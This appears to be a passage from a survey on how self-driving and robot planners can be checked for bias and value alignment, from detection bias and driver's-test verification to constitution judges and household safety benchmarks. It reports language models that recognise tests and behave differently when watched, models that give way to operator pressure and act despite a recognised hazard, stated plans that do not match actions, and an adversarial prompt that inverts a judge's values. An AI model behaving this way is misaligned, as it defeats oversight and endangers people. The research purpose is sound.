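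The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant average difference. Three of the eight detectors did show a significant difference, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also reports slightly better results for darker skin with a newer detector, though on general photographs rather than street scenes. However, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. Their own study of about 195,000 pedestrians in European cities examined posture instead. Detectors did worse on people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. The most accurate of the eight detectors also had the smallest differences between postures.

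Unequal treatment can also begin after a vehicle has detected a pedestrian. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a car should stop in 3,157 written scenes, changing only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3 answered that the car should stop 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, 61% for women and 10% for people described as paralysed. The differences for GPT-4o were small and mostly not statistically significant.

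The researchers could not hold the scene constant with images, so they compared scenes in which the model itself had classified the pedestrian as wanting to cross and the car as needing to stop. In those scenes, Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classed as "fair white" and 0% of those it classed as dark-skinned. Another model, SPHINX, stopped for 20% of those it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white. These are small general-purpose models, and one that stops for at most 7% of either group is unfit to drive regardless of the disparity. The written test, which changes the description of a person and checks whether the plan changes, is still useful for any planner that receives descriptions of people.

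### How a missed pedestrian makes a plan unfair

That check cannot find a bias in detection, because the planner has no description to change for a person the detector missed. If the detector misses a child, the software predicts no path and calculates no risk for the child. A planner that divides risk among road users, like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built, then does so without counting the child.

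Suppose a car gives every pedestrian it detects enough room to keep their risk at 0.01, and passes closer to those it misses, at a risk of 0.05. With the overall miss rates that Li and colleagues found for adults and children, the average risk is

adults: 0.762 × 0.01 + 0.238 × 0.05 ≈ 0.020

children: 0.561 × 0.01 + 0.439 × 0.05 ≈ 0.028

Children face about 40% more risk, although the planner applies the same rule to everyone. The planner records a risk of 0.01 for every adult and child, so a fairness check on its records finds no gap. The missed children are absent from the data, like the bank's missing repayments. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a car sees a pedestrian in many successive images and may also have lidar.

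A planner can help find people its detector has missed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with a quick, low-resolution scan of the scene. The program then inserts an imaginary object at one place after another and tests whether the object would change the car's action. It uses high resolution to examine the places where the action would change and the detected objects that the current action depends on, and repeats the process until the action stops changing. On three driving datasets, the program chose the same action as it would have after scanning the whole image at high resolution in about 98% of cases, using about a quarter of the pixels.

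This might especially help children, who appear small in the image, but the researchers did not compare groups. The method also aims only to match the high-resolution detector, so it would still miss any child that detector misses. To measure the unfairness, an auditor would need scenes in which people have marked every pedestrian, and would have to compare the car's plans with those it would make if it detected them all. Nashed and colleagues point out that auditing a self-driving car's decisions requires the car and its entire software, which outside researchers rarely have.

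## Testing a planner's values with a few questions

Examiners who cannot obtain a car's software may still be able to question its planner. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes how to write a "driver's test", a short, fixed list of questions whose answers show whether a planner's values agree with a particular person's. The same list works for every planner. Methods that learn rewards from people, such as assistance games, bring a machine's objective closer to a person's but provide no way to check that they have succeeded. Checking is easier than learning the rewards, because the examiner doesn't need the planner's exact reward function, only evidence that it leads to behaviour the person would accept.

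Because the examiner supplies the right answers, the test can also detect a faulty planner like Carey's robot, whose reward function had a sign error that the robot's own uncertainty could not reveal.

### Exact and approximate alignment

Brown and colleagues define alignment by how much the planner's behaviour is worth to the person. A planner with policy π is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V(s, π) ≤ ε for every state s

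Here V(s, π) is the expected total reward from state s onward when the planner follows π, and V*(s) is the highest expected total that any policy could achieve. Both use the person's reward function, not the planner's. Exact alignment means ε is 0, so the person could not improve on the policy in any state. If rewards are measured in minutes, an ε of 1 allows behaviour up to one minute worse than the best available. The condition must hold in every state, so good choices at most junctions cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere.

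A few answers can reveal a planner's whole policy only if they are connected to the rest of its behaviour. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the planner is rational, meaning it always maximises the expected total of some reward function. They also assume that the planner's reward function and the person's are weighted sums of the same features.

Suppose the person considers plan a best in some situation and plan b worse. If the planner agrees, its weights w′ satisfy

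w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

where Φ(a) and Φ(b) list the total features of each plan, such as minutes and close passes. Each right answer rules out all the reward functions that break the inequality. The examiner can stop when every reward function that remains ranks the person's best actions strictly above all others in every state. Whatever such a planner then chooses, the person would also have considered it best.

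The inequality must be strict to exclude indifferent planners. A reward function that gives zero to everything never ranks a bad plan above a good one, but a planner that uses it might do anything.

A large map produces many inequalities, most of which follow from others. A linear program can find the redundant ones, which the examiner drops from the test.

### A test for the two-route car

The car from the earlier example weighs minutes against close passes of cyclists. Suppose the examiner counts a close pass as 5 minutes of delay. The planner has an unknown penalty m for each minute and p for each close pass, and the examiner asks it to choose between two pairs of routes:

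| Choice | Examiner's totals | Right answer | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes with one close pass, or 14 with none | 15 and 14 | 14 minutes | 10m + p > 14m, so p > 4m |
| 10 minutes with one close pass, or 16 with none | 15 and 16 | 10 minutes | 10m + p < 16m, so p < 6m |

A planner that answers both questions correctly treats a close pass as worse than a 4-minute delay but not as bad as a 6-minute one. Both inequalities can hold only if m is above zero, so the answers also rule out a planner that is indifferent to delay.

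The answers settle many choices that the examiner never mentioned. Any planner that passed the test treats the two extra close passes on route C as worse than an 8-minute delay, so it won't take that route to save one minute. In general, the answers settle every choice in which avoiding a close pass takes 4 minutes or less, or 6 minutes or more.

The test doesn't cover choices between those limits. Suppose the alternative to the 10-minute route takes 14.5 minutes and has no close pass. The examiner would take the alternative. A planner that counts a close pass as 4.2 minutes would answer both test questions correctly but pass the cyclist closely here, because its total for the 10-minute route is 14.2 minutes. If the alternative takes 15.5 minutes, the examiner would accept the close pass, but a planner that counts it as 5.8 minutes would take the longer route.

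If the map contains no such choices, passing the two-question test proves exact alignment. If it does, the planner's route may be worse than the examiner's, but by less than one minute, on the examiner's count, for each close pass by which the two routes differ. Every planner that passes the test is therefore ε-aligned with ε equal to 1 on trips where the routes never differ by more than one close pass. The test does not check alignment on features it leaves out, such as hard braking.

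### What each kind of access can prove

Brown and colleagues proved that exact verification is possible with four kinds of access to a rational planner and impossible with a fifth. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

| What the examiner can obtain | Questions needed | What a pass can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's reward weights | 1 | Exact alignment |
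| Its rewards for single states | At most k | Exact alignment |
| Its values for states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Exact alignment |
| Its preferences between trajectories | Grows with the logarithm of the precision required | Exact alignment |
| Its observed actions | No finite number is enough | A probability |

Rewards for single states give a set of linear equations, which the examiner solves for the weights. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so an examiner working from values must first subtract that discounted value to find the reward. With 10 features and actions that have up to four possible results, this takes at most 50 questions.

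Observed actions are weaker evidence than answers to questions because they do not show whether the planner values another action equally. A car that tosses a coin between two routes takes the right one ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, and more observations lower that probability but never bring it to zero. The car is still rational under a reward function that is zero everywhere. A truthful answer to a question about its preferences would reveal that it has none.

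Observation can still support an estimate. If a car takes the right route on 299 independent occasions in the same situation, the examiner can be 95% confident that it errs there less than 1% of the time. But that covers one situation. *Value Alignment Verification* compares three ways of choosing where to look:

- The critical-states method asks about states where the best action is worth much more than the average one.
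- The machine-teaching method asks about each step along the trajectories that would best teach the person's reward function to a learner.
- The black-box method asks only about the states behind the inequalities that remain after the linear program has removed the rest.

These tests never fail an aligned planner, but they can all pass a misaligned one. In simulated grids, the critical-states method needed many more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function was no more complicated. The machine-teaching method was nearly always right. The black-box method needed the fewest questions but passed more misaligned planners than machine teaching did. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes a simpler check for real robots, which compares the robot's path with one that a person demonstrated. A match is evidence about that path and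 similar ones.

### Two constructed environments

All these tests apply to a single environment, and a car needs to behave well on roads that nobody has built yet. Brown and colleagues also proved that two specially constructed environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment that has the same states and the same reward function for the person. The actions available and their effects may differ. The test works as follows:

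1. Rescale the person's rewards so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1.
2. In every other state, give the planner two actions. It can stay where it is forever, or it can gamble, which leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise.
3. In one environment, set each state's α slightly below the person's reward for that state. The planner should stay everywhere.
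4. In the other, set each α slightly above it. The planner should gamble everywhere.

For each state, the two test probabilities lie ε(1 − γ)/2 above and below the person's rating, where γ is the discount factor. If ε is 1 and γ is 0.9, that distance is 0.05, so for a state the person rates at 0.6, the planner should refuse a 55% chance of the best state and accept a 65% chance. If it does both, its rating lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Ratings this close in every state guarantee ε-alignment. Checking a known reward function always takes two environments, but the number needed to learn an unknown one in a similar way grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

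The theorem requires the examiner to know the right reward for every state and to be able to construct worlds with any physics. Each of the two queries requires a complete policy, so a planner with a million states must supply about two million actions. The guarantee holds only for discount factors up to the one used to build the test, because the permitted distance shrinks as the discount factor γ rises. At γ = 0.99, the distance is 0.005. The proof also divides by the difference between the planner's best and worst rewards, so it does not cover a planner that rates every state alike, which could choose all the right actions by luck.

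### From the island to the road

In one experiment, a robot on a small island had to reach a green square. The examiner's reward function gave 50 for the green square, −1 for each white square of land and −50 for each blue square of water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational planner with the same features. One tested whether the planner would rather reach the green square than cross more land, and the other whether it would rather cross land than water.

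The driving experiment was harder because its states were continuous and the examiner could not write down a reward function. A program chose pairs of trajectories near another car and asked a simulated person which was better. It then discarded redundant questions and those on which the person's preference was too slight to matter. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them had only six questions, chosen from 100 the person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers hardly improved accuracy.

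The researchers counted a planner as truly aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than a thousand. The 100% figure therefore means that six questions gave the same verdicts as a much longer test of the same kind. This is good evidence that the method shortens a test well, but it is no evidence that the long test captures good driving.

A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy. About half the planners were meant to be aligned, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and also decided which planners were aligned, by judging whether one trajectory from each seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that this misses bad behaviour in states that a reasonable drive rarely reaches. The 72% was also the highest accuracy across several settings of ε. Raising ε removed close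 questions, which at first stopped the test from failing good planners but later let more bad ones through. For a car, passing a bad planner is a much worse error than failing a good one, but accuracy counts both equally.

Better evidence would need judgements from more people. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes human verdicts as the closest to the intended task but costly to obtain. A reusable test lowers the cost per planner, since people answer once and the examiner can use their answers to test any number of planners.

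### Planners that break the assumptions

Real planners are only approximately rational. Hajieghrary and colleagues' tiered controller sometimes ran out of time before finding the best plan, so testing its weights would not have been enough to predict all of its driving.

The assumption of shared features is more dangerous on a road. Suppose the examiner considers a pass close if it leaves less than 1.5 metres, but the planner's software uses 1 metre. The planner could answer both route questions correctly and then pass cyclists at 1.2 metres without counting those passes as close. Brown and colleagues reply that designers can make features as complex as they like, that newer methods let a robot detect when its features cannot explain what a person does, and that an approximate match can still make a useful test. Their pilot offers some support for the last point, but 72% is far below what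 a licence to drive would require.

An examiner can at least test whether the planner adds up its features as assumed. One question could offer a 20-minute trip with two close passes or a 24-minute trip with one, and another could offer a 10-minute trip with one close pass or a 14-minute trip with none. In both, avoiding one close pass adds 4 minutes, so the planner should choose the same way each time. A planner that penalises only the first close pass of a trip would get the question about shorter trips right and the one about longer trips wrong.

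Without any assumptions about the planner, no general test exists. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs. If a checker could decide, for every program, whether its outputs would always satisfy a given standard, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned". The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

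Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses a different formalism and disputes how far this reasoning extends. Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can determine if an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so it may be possible to decide whether a machine is moral.

Even if Melo and colleagues are right, their result is about the set of all programs, and designers can limit themselves to a class they know how to check. If a program always finishes and takes inputs of fixed length, a checker could in principle try every input. But a 300-bit input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, which is too many to try, so Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from proven parts, or screening each output and replacing any that fails with a default known to be acceptable. A car may have no such default, because even stopping, which is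 usually safe, is dangerous on a railway crossing.

The driver's test avoids the theorem in the same way, by covering only rational planners with known features. A manufacturer can show that its planner belongs to this class by building it around an explicit list of weights and verifying the program that optimises them. An examiner who can't inspect the planner's internals has to assume that it belongs.

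### Models that recognise a test

A test also fails if the planner behaves differently on the road than it did in the test. The evidence for this comes from language models, some of which can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often identified their precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared several model families and found that larger models were better at recognising tests.

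A model's answers rarely show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models with public weights. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could separate test questions from real conversations better than chance in all six, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it had recognised a test. Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in style, so the classifier's success does not prove that the models used the distinction.

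Other evidence shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task. Anthropic's own audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

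Tests can make a model look worse as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. An examiner therefore cannot discount every score by a standard amount.

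Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish a system that is aligned everywhere from one that complies only under test. Tests can still expose failures, but ruling out conditional compliance requires information from inside the system. Reading a planner's reward weights would supply some of this information, provided those weights control the driving.

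A driving system built on a large learned model might detect that it is being tested, although an ordinary route planner that adds up minutes and penalties cannot. The two constructed environments would be especially easy to detect, since no real road offers a choice between standing still forever and gambling on the best or worst state in the world. If the list of questions is short and fixed, a manufacturer can also train its planner on them, which weakens the test even when the planner cannot detect it.

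### Testing against fresh requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a test that changes every time. Their main example is driving, as it was for responsibility-sensitive safety, which they had earlier helped to devise. They use a large collection of requirements instead of a single reward function. Each requirement limits the average loss, measured from 0 to 1, in one type of situation. For example, it might set a maximum probability of collision when a hazard appears. Because every requirement has its own limit, excellent driving on empty roads cannot make up for collisions.

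The examiner draws requirements at random, tests the finished planner on fresh situations for each, and accepts it only if it stays within every limit. Let q be the share of requirements that a planner may break, g the margin by which it must exceed a limit before this counts, and δ the largest acceptable chance of passing a planner that breaks more than q. The numbers needed, rounded up, are

requirements = 2 ln(1/δ) / q

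situations for each requirement = ln 2 / (2g²)

With q and δ at 5% and g at 0.1, the examiner needs 120 requirements and 35 situations for each, or 4,200 trials. But a margin of 0.1 is generous. If the loss is the probability of hitting a hazard, a planner could exceed the limit by ten collisions per hundred hazards without counting as a violator. Reducing g to 0.01 and q to 1% raises the total to about 2.1 million trials.

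That is far more than six questions, but the method does not require the planner to be rational or to share the examiner's features. It does assume the requirements represent what people want, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave as an open problem. The planner must also stay fixed. If engineers adjust it after a failure, they need fresh requirements for the next attempt.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the robot itself estimate whether it has seen enough demonstrations to perform above a set threshold. A teacher can use this estimate to decide when to stop, but the estimate relies on the robot's own model of the task, so it cannot replace an outside test.

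Fresh requirements prevent a planner from memorising the answers, but it might still detect that it is being tested. To make tests harder to recognise, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details and runs the new model on them before release. Engineers could test a car's planner the same way, using recorded drives. However, a recording stops being realistic once the new planner acts differently from the old one, because the other drivers in the recording cannot react.

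## Checking plans written by language models

Some robots and cars now get their plans from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and often images. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's robots use two models. One takes a request in ordinary words, works out the steps and tracks progress, and the other turns each step into movements.

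Ordinary words have an advantage over a list of facts, because a model trained on human writing has some idea of what people leave unsaid. A classical planner will throw the fragile parcel at the door unless somebody has specified that it is fragile, while a language model has probably learned how people treat parcels. The disadvantage is that the plan may be harder to check. The model may have no separate list of weights for minutes and close passes, and no stated preconditions and effects that would let an examiner confirm the plan by hand. The examiner can then inspect only the request, the plan and the robot's behaviour.

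### Translating principles into planning code

One option is to have the language model write the missing formal parts and leave the planning to a conventional planner. Zhong and two colleagues built a prototype that does this, which Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) describe in *Principles2Plan*. It uses PDDL, the standard notation for writing down facts, actions and goals, and has four steps:

1. The user supplies the planning problem in PDDL, along with any assumptions and the principles that should apply, such as beneficence or privacy.
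2. The language model proposes rules for that situation in ordinary language and explains each one. The user edits them and rates the importance of each ethical feature, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5.
3. The language model turns the rules into code, which the user compares with the wording.
4. A program converts the code into action costs, and a planner looks for a plan with a low total. The user sees this plan next to the one that the same planner finds without the rules.

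The rules have to fit the situation because the same principle can support different actions in different circumstances. In Zhong and colleagues' example, an unauthorised shortcut may be justified for a passenger who urgently needs a hospital, but not for one on a leisure trip. Because breaking a rule adds a penalty, the planner can still return a plan when every route to the goal breaks one. The formal double-effect principle, by contrast, can forbid every option.

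In an earlier test of the method with a version of DeepSeek-R1, the generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and the model successfully produced code 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues admit that these results are not exceptional. The two measures are also of little use for detecting the most worrying error, a rule that looks right but means something else. Two sentences that differ only by a "not" can get a high similarity score, and code can run without errors while expressing the wrong rule.

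Suppose a care home wants its robot to respect privacy, and the model writes "never enter a bedroom" where the staff meant "never enter while the resident is dressing". The planner will avoid bedrooms, and a resident in bed won't get their medicine. A user could catch this in step 2, but only someone who can read PDDL could catch a mistake introduced in step 3. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experts they built the system for probably can't read it.

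### Sending a plan back for correction

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that has a language model write the plan and uses formal methods to check it. A set of critics tests each plan. Hard critics handle questions with definite answers, such as whether a trip stays within budget. For classical plans, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that confirms each action's preconditions and applies its effects. Soft critics, which may be language models themselves, judge things like style and how well the plan fits people's preferences.

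A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, the model tries again, and the loop continues until at least the hard critics accept a plan. People help write the action model once per domain and clarify the request once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because repeated prompting takes too much of their time and because they can unknowingly lead the model to the answer.

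On its own, GPT-4 produced plans that ran without errors and reached the goal only about 12% of the time. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. When the researchers disguised the names in Blocksworld, success was about 10%. Changing names makes no difference to a conventional planner, so they concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans instead of working them out.

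Later results have weakened the claim in their title. The best model on a Microsoft benchmark of household tasks, a version of Claude, scored 76.5%. In that benchmark, the model sees only the current and previous images, its past actions and whether each one worked. The argument for an outside check doesn't depend on the title's claim, because a robot that fails nearly a quarter of its tasks still needs one.

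A plan that passes VAL can still have the wrong goal or cause harm. A designer could add a hard critic for values, such as the deontological check, which is quick enough to run every round.

A critic that misses some harmful plans is a more serious problem when the model can make repeated attempts. Suppose a critic misses 5% of harmful plans, and the model proposes 15 harmful plans in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing fewer attempts, or by giving the accepted plan to another critic whose objections the model has never seen.

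### Judging instructions against a written constitution

Many values are hard to put into code. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge a robot's instructions against a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The judge also receives a camera image and a description of the robot's situation. It answers whether the instruction breaks the constitution, gives a reason, cites the rule and suggests a fix. When a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the judge finds a violation and suggests turning the stove off first.

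The Google DeepMind researchers generated most of their constitutions automatically. From a photograph of an ordinary home or office, a model generates an idea for a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator draws it in. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Another process looks for situations in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule. For example, it changed Asimov's ban on injuring people to let a robot perform life-saving surgery.

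Their ASIMOV benchmark measures how often the judge agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. In an adversarial version, the prompt tells the judge to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
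| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3% that Sermanet and colleagues highlight is an average of the two versions. In normal use, the long constitution improved agreement by only about four points, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. Some of the four-point gain may come from a difference in the question, since a judge with no constitution was asked more vaguely whether the instruction was undesirable. A long constitution is mainly useful as a safeguard against a judge whose own values have gone wrong. Sermanet and colleagues consider human review of the constitution essential, but this one is hard to review because it has about 300,000 characters, the length of a short book.

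The judge can also misapply a sensible rule. In a live demonstration, it correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and rejected using the knife on a hand. In another run, it rejected cutting the banana because it classified bananas as fragile.

The judge may also overlook the same hazards as the planner. If each misses 10% of hazards independently, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same hazards, together they miss 10%, and the judge catches nothing that the planner missed. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. The benchmark may not reveal this, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote most of the test situations and rules. People supplied the labels, but they could label only the situations they were given. Basing some of those situations on hospital injury reports helps, because the injuries really happened.

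Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a check on a driving model that attackers had already manipulated. With suitable prompts, the second model caught the dangerous command in all seven situations. But every command in the test was dangerous, so a model that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

A model that judges plans must also recognize hazards. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenes on average. On video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. The researchers also gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke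 the limits, though giving the models more time to reason helped.

Newer tests require the judge to do more than answer questions. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced in July 2026, measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and in responding to people nearby. If someone comes too close, the model can trigger a safe stop.

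### Refusing hazardous household tasks

Researchers can also give an agent dangerous tasks instead of inspecting rules. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains 750 tasks for a simulated home, 450 hazardous and 300 safe. The agent receives an instruction and a view of the room, and returns a plan or a refusal. The simulator carries out the plan, and the researchers check the final state of the room. The simulator can't represent some states, such as "wet", so GPT-4 also judges whether the plan would have worked. Its judgments agreed with those of human raters about 91% of the time.

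Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs running on GPT-4. The most cautious refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks, and most refused none. One design, CoELA, refused none and reached the dangerous result only 16% of the time, but this was mostly because it planned badly, so the low rate doesn't show that it was safe.

To separate caution from incompetence, the researchers compared hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar difficulty. If an agent completes a share θ of the safe tasks, and α is the probability that it recognises a hazard and deliberately fails, it should complete θ(1 − α) of the hazardous tasks it doesn't refuse. For an agent that completes 60% of the safe tasks and 45% of those hazardous ones, α is 25%. Out of every 100 such hazardous tasks, it fails 15 deliberately and 40 through bad planning. For every agent in the study, bad planning caused more failures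 than refusal and deliberate failure combined, so a better planner would have made these agents more dangerous.

The wording of the request mattered too. The most cautious agent was better at recognising harm when the request named it than when it described actions that would cause it. The agent refused 48% of the most abstract instructions, such as "causing harm to property", but 19% of the most concrete, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on.

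Yin and colleagues then added a GPT-4 filter that examined each step and stopped the plan if a step seemed unsafe. It blocked some hazardous tasks but also many safe ones. It barely helped with long tasks where the danger came from leaving something undone, such as not turning off a stove. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in IS-Bench, which has 161 household scenarios. Prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks, a drawback that would not show up in a benchmark with no harmless tasks.

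### Acting despite a recognised hazard

Current models are much better at recognising danger than GPT-4, which is now several generations old. However, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that many agents can perceive hazards but fail to plan safely around them.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tests six current models on the same eleven tasks in six formats, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The instruction is always harmless in itself, but the scene makes it dangerous to carry out. In one task, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The safe response is to decline and tell a person. If the model declines, the operator insists up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. Each hazardous task follows one or two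 ordinary ones, to make the models less likely to recognise a test.

Across all the models, the share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm:

| Model | Chat | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

These three models have publicly available weights, and they account for the whole increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in all six formats with no clear trend, and two GPT-6 models never exceeded 10%. Alt concludes that text-based safety tests do not predict how the same models behave as robot controllers. This is clearly true of DeepSeek, whose chat answers were as safe as those of the GPT models, but for the three closed models, chat answers were a reasonable guide to the average rate.

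In the knife task, the models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 runs when they had to give a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot one step at a time. The unsafe rate was higher with the arm than in chat for all eleven tasks, but with so few tasks, a different selection could change the exact percentages a lot.

In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model pointed out the hazard before acting. Some of these runs began with a refusal, and models gave way to the operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. A separate program could block the next action whenever the model's output mentions a hazard. But in step-by-step control, the models never mentioned the hazard in 32% of the unsafe runs, so the program would have missed those. It might also have stopped some harmless tasks, since the safest models in the study already tended to be overcautious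 when there was no hazard.

### Driving models that state their plans

Some driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and output movements. These systems write a sentence about what they will do and why, then produce a trajectory. If the sentence reliably described the trajectory, a judge could check the sentence against written rules. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can write that it will yield to a pedestrian or cyclist and then produce a trajectory that doesn't. In some designs, the text and the trajectory come from the same processed images, and neither depends on the other.

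Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models by changing the text while keeping the scene the same. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and had the model produce a new trajectory. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased the original text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. Changing the meaning moved the trajectory much less than blanking out the cameras did. In a second test, they erased the object the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and had the model write a new explanation and trajectory. They concluded from both tests that the explanations are only weakly connected to the driving.

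The weak connection between explanation and movement appeared in models with different designs. AutoVLA produces its explanation and then its movements in one sequence, so the explanation is part of the input for each movement. In another of the four models, the trajectory planner receives numbers from the language model instead of the written text. A judge that read only the text couldn't reliably predict what either car would do. Even when a car follows a sentence such as "nudge left", the sentence doesn't specify how closely the car will pass a cyclist.

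Developers can train a model so that its explanation and trajectory agree more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model when its explanation makes it more confident in its trajectory. This could make the explanation a better guide to the driving, but a model can also earn the reward by consistently explaining and carrying out a bad plan. A monitor can also compare the explanation with the trajectory while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines why this is difficult. The explanation refers to things in the scene, as in "yield to the cyclist", while the trajectory is a list of coordinates, so the monitor has to work out where the cyclist is and what yielding would look like.

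According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), methods like these measure or encourage agreement, but guarantees still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model. Such a program can check a trajectory directly against a rulebook or risk limit and replace it if it fails, whether or not the model's explanation is true. The program does need an accurate description of the scene, which the Cruise taxi's software did not have.

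## Where the values used in a check come from

Before a plan can be checked, somebody has to choose the standards, such as the rules in a rulebook, the limit on risk, the penalty for a close pass, the value of −1 for pushing a man off a bridge, or the right answers to a driver's test. In most experiments so far, researchers chose these standards themselves, which is reasonable for testing a method but not for deciding how cars treat the public. The main alternatives are to ask people what they want, adopt a code written by experts, or follow the law.

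### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest attempt to ask people is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they thought was better. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

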